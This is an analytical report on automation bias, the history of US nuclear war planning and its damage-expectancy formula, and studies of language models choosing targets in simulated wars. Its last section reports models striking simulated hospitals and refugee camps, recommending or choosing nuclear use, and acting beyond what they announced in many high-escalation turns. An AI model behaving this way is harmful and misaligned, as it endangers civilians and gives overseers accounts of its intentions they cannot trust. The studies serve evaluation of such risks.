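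An aid's good record can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a planning tool really produces workable plans 97 per cent of the time, an officer will see on average about 32 good plans for every bad one, and may have stopped looking for bad plans by the time one appears.

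Explanations do not reliably prevent misplaced trust either. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review which found that designs work best when they make people engage with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A one-sentence explanation under each plan of why the software chose it might reassure an officer more than it helps.

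Holding people accountable for the result seems to help. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Training may also help, but the West Point comparison was not a randomized trial of it. To run one, an army would have to randomly assign some officers to a course and compare their errors with those of officers who had not yet taken it.

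The legal scholar Anna Rosalie Greipl doubts that safeguards at the moment of decision are enough. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), she argues that a system's assumptions about what counts as a threat shape an officer's view of a case long before approval. If software that watches how people walk flags a disabled man as dangerous, and the officer shares its assumptions, a few more minutes of thought may not reveal the error. Her argument is not experimental evidence, but it relates to the main gap in the experiments, nearly all of which concern answers that people can see. An officer who has already thought of hitting the pumping station will notice if it is missing from the list, but one who starts with the list probably won't.

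## What the American nuclear war plan shows about menus of options

Nobody has measured how a ranked or padded list of options affects military planners' choices. American nuclear planning provides a long record of a similar arrangement, in which a staff writes the menu and the president chooses from it. The first complete war plan, finished in 1960, gave presidents a few enormous attacks to choose from. Their advisers soon began asking for smaller ones, but the first plan written under guidance for limited attacks did not take effect until 1976. Declassified papers show how a formula made the attacks so large and why civilian leaders found them hard to change.

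### One attack in several sizes

By the late 1950s the US Air Force, Navy and Army all had nuclear weapons, and their commanders kept assigning weapons to the same targets. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a single coordinated plan of attack, so in 1960 he gave the planning to a new joint staff at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62.

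*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) collects the surviving papers on the plan for the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington. If American leaders had struck first, on warning of a Soviet attack, the full force would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, or about three per target. If they had retaliated with only the forces on high alert, they would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities. A 1960 estimate put the deaths from the full attack at 285 million. Another estimate from the period, reported in *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (National Security Archive, 2011), was 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths.

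The options differed in how many weapons were ready to launch, but they all used the same list of targets. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, questioned the plan to use five weapons on some military targets even in retaliation, when Soviet bombers might already have left their airfields. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked what would happen if China was not in the war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, General Thomas Power, who led both Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, hoped nobody would think of sparing China "because it would really screw up the plan".

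Power's staff made the same argument more formally, writing that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out any category of target would reduce its effectiveness. If effectiveness means damage to the listed targets, this is true by definition, because sparing any target, even one in a country that is not at war, then counts as a loss. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, describes the plan as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces.

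Eisenhower had tried to prevent this outcome. In 1958 he saw a study that put one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and he asked instead for the targets whose loss "would most economically paralyze the Soviet nation". But in February 1960 he approved a mixed list of military and urban targets as the basis for planning. Kistiakowsky showed him the results that November, two months before he left office, and Eisenhower said they frightened "the devil out of me".

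The Air Force argued that Strategic Air Command should do the planning because it owned powerful computers, and the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, apparently found this persuasive. In October 1960 a Navy investigation concluded that computers did less than 5 per cent of the command's targeting work. The Navy was a rival with a reason to play down the computers' role. But if its figure is even roughly right, Strategic Air Command won control of the options partly on the promise of its computers, while its staff still worked out most of them by hand.

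### How a required percentage sets the number of weapons

Damage expectancy is the probability that a planned nuclear attack does the required damage to its target. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a description of the planning process by Congress's auditors, gives the formula:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

A weapon arrives if it survives until launch, works and penetrates the defences, so planners multiply those three probabilities to get the first term. The second term depends on the weapon's power and accuracy, the height of the burst, and the size and hardness of the target.

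Take an invented missile with a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch, a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.95 chance of penetrating:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.81

If it arrives, it has a 0.9 chance of doing the required damage:

0.81 × 0.9 = 0.73

Two such missiles, succeeding or failing independently, give:

1 − (1 − 0.73)² = 0.93

If the guidance requires 0.70, one missile is enough for the target. A requirement of 0.90 takes two missiles, 0.95 takes three and 0.99 takes four. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in February 1961 that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force needed and that raising it to 99 per cent would double it.

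The actual requirements were near the end of the range that takes the most weapons. Working from partly censored papers, Burr infers that the guidance for SIOP-62 called for a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy, complained that the plan went as high as 97 per cent for 202 aimpoints. In 1964 the requirement for the most important nuclear targets was 95 per cent, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). When McNamara asked how many weapons these standards would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the answer was three of 80 kilotons each, with a combined yield about eleven times that of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

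Cautious estimates add still more weapons. GAO found that planners tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. If they lower each of the four probabilities in the example by 0.05, one missile gives a probability of 0.59 and two give 0.83, so meeting the 0.90 requirement takes three. If the original estimates were right, three missiles give 0.98, which is a higher standard than anyone chose. The National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors* notes that the results of a strike depend on such estimates as well as on the weapons, because planners use the estimates to allocate the weapons.

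New estimates can also raise the total when the targets themselves have not changed. GAO reports that American analysts revised their estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets several times, and that only one revision followed Soviet work to strengthen them. A higher hardness estimate lowers the damage expectancy, which commanders could read as a need for more or better weapons.

If planners assign enough weapons to a target to make sure that one arrives, several usually will. McNamara's briefing covered a case with four weapons on one aimpoint. Planners gave weapons in the alert force a 74.5 per cent chance of arriving, so three of the four would arrive on average. McNamara thought the fallout could be "fantastic". Burke objected that the planners' "box score" counted a weapon that missed as a zero, even though misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

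The planners had some support from the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which checked the alert force's attack on industrial targets and concluded that the attack was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the required damage. This doesn't refute the charge of overkill, because an attack that exactly meets its guidance is still excessive if the guidance requires too much damage.

Conventional planners use the same formula. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) warns them against a common mistake: combining the damage probabilities of several aircraft first, then multiplying by the chance of arrival. For the two missiles above, this would give 0.99 × 0.81, or 0.80. The result can never exceed 0.81 however many weapons the planner adds, so a program with this error would keep assigning weapons to the target and still report that it had missed the requirement of 0.90.

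Damage expectancy remains in use. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 instruction on the tests that supply the reliability and accuracy figures used to calculate it.

### The fire that planners left out

These calculations based the probability of damage on blast alone. Senior officers immediately noticed that they left out the fires a nuclear explosion starts in a city. Burke wrote in late 1960 that counting only blast produced "damage levels and population casualties beyond those which appear to be required". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, made the same complaint a few weeks later, but the 1974 guidance still left out fire.

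Suppose the requirement in the example is 0.80. One missile scores 0.73 when planners count only blast, so they assign two. If fire would raise an arriving missile's chance of causing the required damage from 0.9 to 0.99, one missile would score 0.804 and the second would be unnecessary. If the requirement were 0.90, counting fire would save nothing at that target, because a single missile has only a 0.81 chance of arriving. Counting fire might still save weapons elsewhere, if one fire destroyed several installations that planners had targeted separately.

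The Stanford scholar Lynn Eden studied the omission in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*. She argues that fire often destroys more than blast, and that scientists could predict it well enough to include it. In *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to Physics Today, she denies that officials conspired to hide the truth. She blames entrenched ways of thinking inside organisations. Planners had learned to think of bombing as blast, so they funded research on blast. This gave them better figures for blast and made fire look even less predictable by comparison.

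A scientist who had spent decades on blast research largely agreed with her. In Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*, he recalls that the teams sent to study the atomic bombings of Japan were told to quantify the blast damage, though their reports also documented the fires. He thinks the first attempts at nuclear targeting might have been different if researchers had put the same effort into fire early on. Another letter in Physics Today highlights her account of repeated delays in the 1980s, when officials kept asking for more work on fire. It also quotes Vice Admiral Michael Colley, who told her that "fire is gravy" because the attack was already devastating without it. Even if fire doesn't change whether an attack is devastating, it changes how many weapons are needed.

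In a harsh review of Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in Physics Today, Peter Zimmerman says that specialists had known about fire for years and that Eden mistook common knowledge for a secret. Fire is also hard to predict. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress reproduced by Atomic Archive, reports that tests had given very contradictory results on the extent to which the blast wave puts out fires started by the flash.

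The uncertainty is a fair reason not to rely on fire to destroy a target, but it doesn't justify leaving fire out of an estimate of deaths, which assumes that fire kills nobody. Cautious planners need a low figure for fire when they ask whether the target will be destroyed and a high one when they ask who else will die, so a single calculation can't be cautious for both purposes. Software that left secondary explosions out of its estimate for the fuel depot because they were hard to model would have the same problem, and the casualty figure on the officer's screen would look just as precise as one that included them.

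### Five large options, then limited ones

The Kennedy administration pressed the military for more options. The first revision of the war plan under McNamara remained massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), and one insider later called its options "five choices for massive retaliation". *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the figures for the five options in 1971.

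| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top leadership | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first | The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities, and top leadership | 3,200 | 2,100 |
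| Retaliate | All categories | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. By 1973 the smallest option had shrunk to 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. A president could also order "withholds", which excluded Moscow, Beijing or a whole country from the attack, so Shoup had won part of his argument.

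President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger received their first briefing on the plan in January 1969, a week after the inauguration. Kissinger came to call it the "horror strategy" and asked for smaller attacks that an enemy might believe a president would order. The Joint Chiefs replied that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. In March 1970 Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command. Its commander reported that the briefers had shown Kissinger the plan's flexibility but that certain aspects "were deliberately not gone into". Kissinger seems to have left unconvinced, because the "limited options" still involved an enormous number of missiles.

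A Pentagon panel began work on alternatives in 1972. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered the military to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options. The options were meant to show an enemy that the United States was serious but wanted to exercise restraint, and to end a war at the lowest possible level of fighting.

A memorandum in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of declassified papers, states that until then presidents had given no guidance on how to plan for a nuclear war and that the Joint Chiefs had developed the only national options. This overstates the case, since Eisenhower had approved the original mix of targets. But he didn't get the plan he wanted, and Nixon also depended on staff to turn his order into planned attacks. The director of the Joint Staff had warned Kissinger in 1973 that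 this work could take two years.

James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, issued the *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* in April 1974. It includes sections on limited and regional options, prohibited categories of target and optional withholds. Burr notes that it covers large attacks in detail but limited attacks only in general terms, perhaps because planners had trouble inventing realistic limited options. The guidance also allowed a damage expectancy of 90 per cent or higher, so some targets would still need several weapons.

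One of the new options resembles the choice at the fuel depot. In December 1974 Strategic Air Command briefed Schlesinger on a limited attack against Soviet oil facilities. According to the Defense Department's *Limited Nuclear Option (LNO) Discussion* (1974), the planners had minimised casualties away from the targets and could reduce them further with less powerful weapons and single-warhead missiles. Schlesinger wanted to avoid unnecessary deaths partly to give the Soviet Union less incentive to escalate. According to the same notes, civilian casualties would be high if the attacks were nuclear.

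### Counterforce and countervalue

In nuclear strategy, counterforce means aiming at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, while countervalue means aiming at its cities and economy. The terms describe an attack's targets and do not specify how much it destroys, so a counterforce attack is not necessarily restrained, nor does a countervalue attack necessarily cause the greatest possible damage.

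The first option in the table, which is almost pure counterforce, used 3,200 weapons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found that even the most precise attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill large numbers of civilians, because explosions at ground level spread fallout. A site-specific attack would instead have hit one chosen base or factory.

The oil option was countervalue because it targeted part of the Soviet economy, but its planners tried to confine the harm to particular sites. Under GAO's categories, a supply depot is a military target and a petroleum refinery is war-supporting industry, so a strike on the armoured brigade's depot would be counterforce, while a strike on the refinery that supplies it would be countervalue. Planners could use one small bomb or four large ones against either target.

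SIOP-62's planners set a required level of damage for each target and added weapons until the attack met it. They did not rank attacks by total destruction, so the plan was not strictly damage-maximising either. But with a long target list, high requirements and thousands of weapons, the result came close to maximising damage. General George Decker, the head of the Army, complained that the plan reflected the capability "of the forces made available" and called for more precise objectives, which he thought could achieve more with the same effort or less.

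### Whether smaller options make force easier to use

In his annual defence report, *Strategic Forces*, Schlesinger (1974) argued that a president needed options "other than suicide or surrender". If the Soviet Union attacked a few bases, a president with only the large plan could only do nothing or start a war that would destroy both countries. Philip Odeen, a member of Kissinger's staff, thought that a limited strike might "stop the war quickly and at a low level of destruction". Critics replied that smaller options made nuclear war thinkable, and so more likely.

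Some of the strongest doubts came from inside the government. General John Meyer, who led Strategic Air Command in 1973, doubted that Soviet leaders in a crisis would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. Kissinger expected them to look for excuses not to escalate, but William Colby, the head of the CIA, warned that they could escalate because of a misunderstanding. State Department planners worried about overconfidence. An earlier Pentagon study had found that the command centres a president would need for a controlled nuclear war might not survive its start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) records that the Carter White House asked in 1977 whether to keep NSDM-242 or cancel it.

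Both sides can be partly right, because a limited option can reduce the damage of an attack and also make an attack more likely. Suppose that in a crisis a president who has only the massive option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it, and that it would kill 100 million people. The expected death toll is 100,000. Now add a limited option that would kill 100,000 people. The president would always start with it, but would be 20 times as likely to use nuclear weapons. The expected toll falls to 22,000 if 1 per cent of limited attacks escalate to the massive one, but rises to 202,000 if 10 per cent do.

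With these invented numbers, limited options save lives only if the chance of escalation is below about 5 per cent. No country has carried out a limited nuclear strike of this kind, so the real chance is unknown. Officials who supported NSDM-242 and those who opposed it disagreed mainly about that chance, and neither side could measure it.

### What carries over to software

The excess in SIOP-62 came largely from a required percentage, and any program that uses such a percentage could produce the same excess. Suppose the small bomb on the depot's pumping station has a damage expectancy of 0.73 and the program requires 0.90. The program will add a second bomb, switch to a bigger one or drop the plan, although nobody asked for more destruction. A designer could reduce the problem by having the program also display the least destructive plan that fell just short of the requirement, with its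 damage expectancy.

AI decision support also resembles nuclear planning in that the people who prepare the menu control it. In the process that GAO describes, the president gives broad guidance, the defence secretary turns it into 14 to 18 pages, and the Joint Staff expands those into an annex of about 250 pages. The target planners then choose the installations and weapons. Each step adds assumptions that the president may never see. In software, the designers who set the weights and filters control the menu in the same way.

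A list of attacks in order of size can also suggest that a war will escalate one step at a time and that each side will recognise the steps. Meyer's doubt applies here too, since the enemy does not see the menu and may not know that a larger option was available. The danger is greatest in conventional strikes on a nuclear-armed country, or on weapons and headquarters that its leaders consider essential. Simulated crises give some evidence of how language models choose among such steps.

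The dispute over ease of use matters more for conventional strikes, because armed forces actually carry them out. A precise option with few expected deaths may replace a more destructive one, or it may lead commanders to attack when they otherwise would not have. An estimate of harm per strike cannot distinguish these cases, so a military would have to record what its commanders would have done without the new option.

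### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear plans take much longer to make. GAO reports that each new plan takes about 18 months, and that significant changes usually wait for the next edition because they could make the current one "unworkable". The difficulty of changing a plan was Power's best argument against sparing China, since aircraft routes and timings depended on one another. A modern program could redraft a conventional plan in minutes to leave out one country or city, so staffs that use such software have much less excuse for a rigid menu.

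Slow planning also gave people time to object. Kistiakowsky spent days at the planning staff's headquarters with a letter from Eisenhower that gave him unusual authority, and Burke and Shoup put their objections in writing. Few officers reviewing an urgent target will have that much time. But the Joint Chiefs still approved SIOP-62, so time to review a plan is of limited use to people who lack the power to change it.

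The nuclear plan also differed from a conventional strike option in its purpose. The United States wanted the plan to deter an attack, so planners could argue that an excessive threat was a safe one. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side", by which he meant a heavier force. Eisenhower disagreed and wanted to "get this thing right down to the deterrence", but both men hoped never to carry the plan out. Commanders do intend to use a conventional strike option, so an unnecessary bomb on the depot endangers the people in the flats as soon as an officer approves it.

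Regular use also lets conventional staffs compare the estimated damage and deaths with what happened and correct the formula, provided somebody investigates. Nuclear planners never had this evidence. Those who made SIOP-62 had tests and two destroyed Japanese cities to go on, and they left the fires in those cities out of the calculation.

The two cases differ most in scale and repetition. A president might face the nuclear choice once, while a targeting officer may approve dozens of options in a shift. The nuclear papers therefore provide little evidence about fatigue, or about growing used to a machine that is nearly always right. They provide better evidence about what happens before anyone makes a choice, a stage not covered by pledges that a human will decide on nuclear use.

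### AI and the search for missile launchers

AI could also affect nuclear strategy directly by finding missiles that an enemy moves to protect them. In 1960 Burke argued against striking first partly because the United States did not know where Soviet missiles were. Satellites soon found the fixed sites, and the Soviet Union later put some missiles on lorries and trains. China and North Korea also rely on mobile launchers. A launcher that has moved since it was last photographed is hard to hit, so its owner can be fairly confident that it could still retaliate after an attack.

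In a 2017 article, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors, computing and accuracy were eroding this protection. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation applied the concern to AI in 2018. Software could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals quickly enough to track launchers as they move. In a crisis, a leader who believed that a first strike would destroy nearly all of the other side's launchers might be tempted to order one. The other side would fear this and have reason to launch early or to let local commanders fire without further permission.

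One reply is that a first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each one. On average ten survive, and a single one might destroy a city. At 0.99, two survive on average, and the chance that none does is 13 per cent. Any missiles on submarines at sea would add to the survivors. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then a lorry carrying a launcher at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away.

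Owners of mobile launchers can also respond with decoys, tunnels, camouflage and jamming. An official American survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, but satellites and image recognition have improved greatly since then.

The replies are weaker for a small arsenal. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it has an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. Geist and Lohn also stress that an enemy's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what the software can do. A government that wrongly thinks its launchers are visible may still put them on hair-trigger alert.

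An attacker could make the opposite mistake and trust the tracking too much. The calculations above assume that each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. If the software misidentifies one decoy design as a real launcher, it will do so wherever that design appears, and many launchers could survive together.

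## Language models choosing targets in simulated wars

Since 2024, researchers have put large language models in charge of fictional countries at war and recorded what the models attack. These simulations can show which options a model picks from a list and how its choice changes when one sentence of the prompt changes, but not what an officer would do with the model's advice.

Two studies from 2024 began this work. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

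Four later studies tested newer language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) counted strikes on civilian sites in simulated air wars. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The other two asked models for recommendations instead of orders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short policy problems. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) posed one nuclear choice in four languages.

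| Study | Models tested | Role | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall, October 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | National leader | Up to three actions a turn from a list of 30 |
| Payne, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | National leader | One of 30 steps, from surrender to nuclear war |
| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B | Adviser | One of two to five responses |
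| Touchent, August 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro 3.1, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | Adviser | A level of pressure from 0 to 10 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have all since released newer models. Later models had already overtaken the three that Drinkall tested when Payne's study appeared. The results describe the versions tested and may not hold for their replacements.

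### Strikes on civilian sites

Drinkall's simulation opens with a surprise attack by one invented country on its neighbour. The same model controls all six countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country can send messages and choose up to three other actions. Fifteen of the 30 available actions are strikes: five on military sites such as airbases, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

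To measure harm, he gave every dual-use and civilian target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths. Each number is the average death toll of the three deadliest attacks on that kind of site that he could clearly identify in a database covering 2015 to 2024. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a hospital as 210 and a residential area as 221.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
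|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Turns 1–4 with a civilian strike | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

All three models attacked civilian sites in some runs, which breaks the rule of distinction. The list described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so a model was unlikely to choose it by mistake.

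Yet the models chose these strikes much less often than chance would. In each run, six countries could take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 actions. A program that used all 252 and picked at random from the 29 options other than messages would make about 43 civilian strikes and 43 dual-use strikes. Even Llama 3.1, which attacked civilian sites most often, chose dual-use sites five times as often as civilian ones.

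Civilian strikes also clustered within runs. Llama's average works out at about 104 strikes in 20 runs and Gemini's at 27 in five, so both models averaged roughly five civilian strikes per run that had any. They differed mainly in how often a run included such strikes. Each country receives a summary of the previous turn, so one country's attack on a hospital may have prompted others to retaliate in kind, but Drinkall did not test this.

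Most strikes on civilian sites came late in the simulated wars. The average expected harm per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each kind of target has a fixed value for expected harm, so the rise came from a change in the mix of targets, not from heavier weapons. The change could have been modest. If the models had spread their strikes evenly within each category, the average would have risen by this amount when the civilian share of these strikes went from 2 to 11 per cent.

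The average is easy to misread because it leaves out strikes on military sites. A model that switched from bombing bridges to bombing remote airbases would get a worse average, though it would probably endanger fewer civilians.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list on which half the actions are strikes may encourage aggression. The casualty values are also rough. The hospital figure averages attacks that killed 471, 100 and 60 people, so a single event accounts for most of it. None of the values reflects the time of day, warnings or the number of people nearby, all of which a real estimate would need to include. No people played the game, so nobody knows whether officers with the same list would have bombed fewer hospitals. The figures compare three models under one set of rules and do not predict how many civilians a model's advice would kill.

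### Military targets or cities

Payne's games allow much greater destruction. Two models each lead a nuclear-armed state that loosely resembles a Cold War superpower, and they choose their moves at the same time. On every turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the other side's move, announces an intention and then picks an action, which may differ from the announcement. Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models see a description of each possible action but not the number Payne uses to rank it.

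At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Most of these attacks were on military targets, and attacks on cities were rare. Payne's list of options largely determined this pattern, which could be mistaken for a preference for military targets. The lower steps of nuclear use on the list are a strike on a military target, an attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and then several tactical strikes. Threats against major cities come higher, and the last step is the destruction of the capital and population centres.

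In these games, choosing a military target usually means choosing less force. A model could choose neither a small strike on a city nor an enormous strike on missile bases, although real counterforce plans have called for thousands of weapons.

The games reached full nuclear war three times, always between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of an accident rule. The rule gives an action at the nuclear levels a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the list, to represent a misunderstanding or a technical failure. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, though some of the paper's footnotes wrongly list full nuclear war as its choice. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the enemy seemed about to strike first.

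GPT-5.2 is still partly responsible despite the accidents. A final warning is one step below full nuclear war, so under these rules choosing it carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of killing the people in the cities.

GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater" and wrote that they avoided population centres. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose full nuclear war, but in 64 per cent of its games it escalated to threatening cities. It wrote that a threat showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". Gemini threatened "a full strategic nuclear launch against Alpha's population centers" unless the other side stopped.

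Such explanations are weak evidence of what drives a choice. The models produced their analysis before choosing, but in games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's analysis often identified that its position was getting worse, and the model then did little about it. Claude's announcements were also unreliable, as its actions went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases at the higher levels of escalation. If a model describes a strike plan as limited, somebody still has to check the target and the weapon.

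The games are also relevant to Schlesinger's hope that a limited nuclear strike might persuade an enemy to stop. After one model used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated less than a fifth of the time. But the opponents were models with no cities to lose, so this is weak evidence of how human leaders would respond.

### Rewards and deadlines

Eight of the 30 options involve a concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 per cent of choices). Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

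A simpler explanation for at least part of this is the scoring rule. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins. A concession therefore moves a player towards defeat. The rules also give no credit for sparing lives, a fault they share with targeting programs that score only expected damage.

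The rules did not make escalation inevitable. In a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, its median peak level was 175 on Payne's scale, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between a threat against cities and a final warning. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline.

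GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Payne hypothesizes that its training rewarded cautious answers, which gave it a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. He could not examine the training to check this.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a deadline. One briefing states that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". Either statement could encourage a nuclear strike even without a deadline.

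Better evidence of the deadline's effect comes from a contest over mineral deposits, in which the briefing does not mention nuclear weapons. The side that holds more territory after 15 turns gets everything, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games against other models. But the winner-takes-all rule may have mattered as much as the deadline. Running the same scenario with and without the time limit would separate their effects.

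Targeting staffs routinely work to deadlines. If lorries are about to empty the fuel depot, an officer might tell a planning model that the strike has to happen within 20 minutes. A model that behaves like GPT-5.2 might respond by proposing a heavier attack, even if a lighter one could arrive in time. None of the four studies tests this with conventional strike plans.

### Small changes to the question

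Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short problems about nuclear policy. In the 76 problems about escalation, a model recommends one of five responses for a named country: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear weapons. The researchers made 9,514 versions of the problems and gave each one to eight models five times, producing 380,560 responses. Scale AI works on military planning software for the Pentagon, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the results do not make a good case for using these models.

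Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

The models' advice varied widely with the name of the country they were advising, although the situation was otherwise the same. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States.

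Some of this may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But American planners might ask a model to predict North Korea's next move. If the model exaggerates that country's readiness to use nuclear weapons, the planners could mistake a pattern in the model's training data for intelligence about North Korea.

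Drinkall found a similar effect in one of his comparisons. Gemini 2.5 made 82 per cent more strikes on dual-use targets when he set the same war in the Middle East instead of the South China Sea. Most of the other differences he found between regions could easily have been due to chance.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences warning that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no clear change.

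The answers varied even when the researchers changed only the order of the options. All five runs gave the same answer on just 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once cannot see this variation. If a planning model would recommend hitting the pumping station in four runs out of five and burning the tanks in the other, the officer might receive the less common answer and assume the model consistently recommends it.

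Changing the language can have a larger effect. In Touchent's test, the model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Level 10, the highest pressure Alpha can apply, is a nuclear launch that eliminates the other country, which cannot retaliate. The model is told that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and its instructions do not mention civilians or morality. Alpha is losing in one version, tied in another, and so far ahead in a third that it will win without launching. Each model answered each version 30 times in each language.

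| Share of answers recommending a launch | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha far ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
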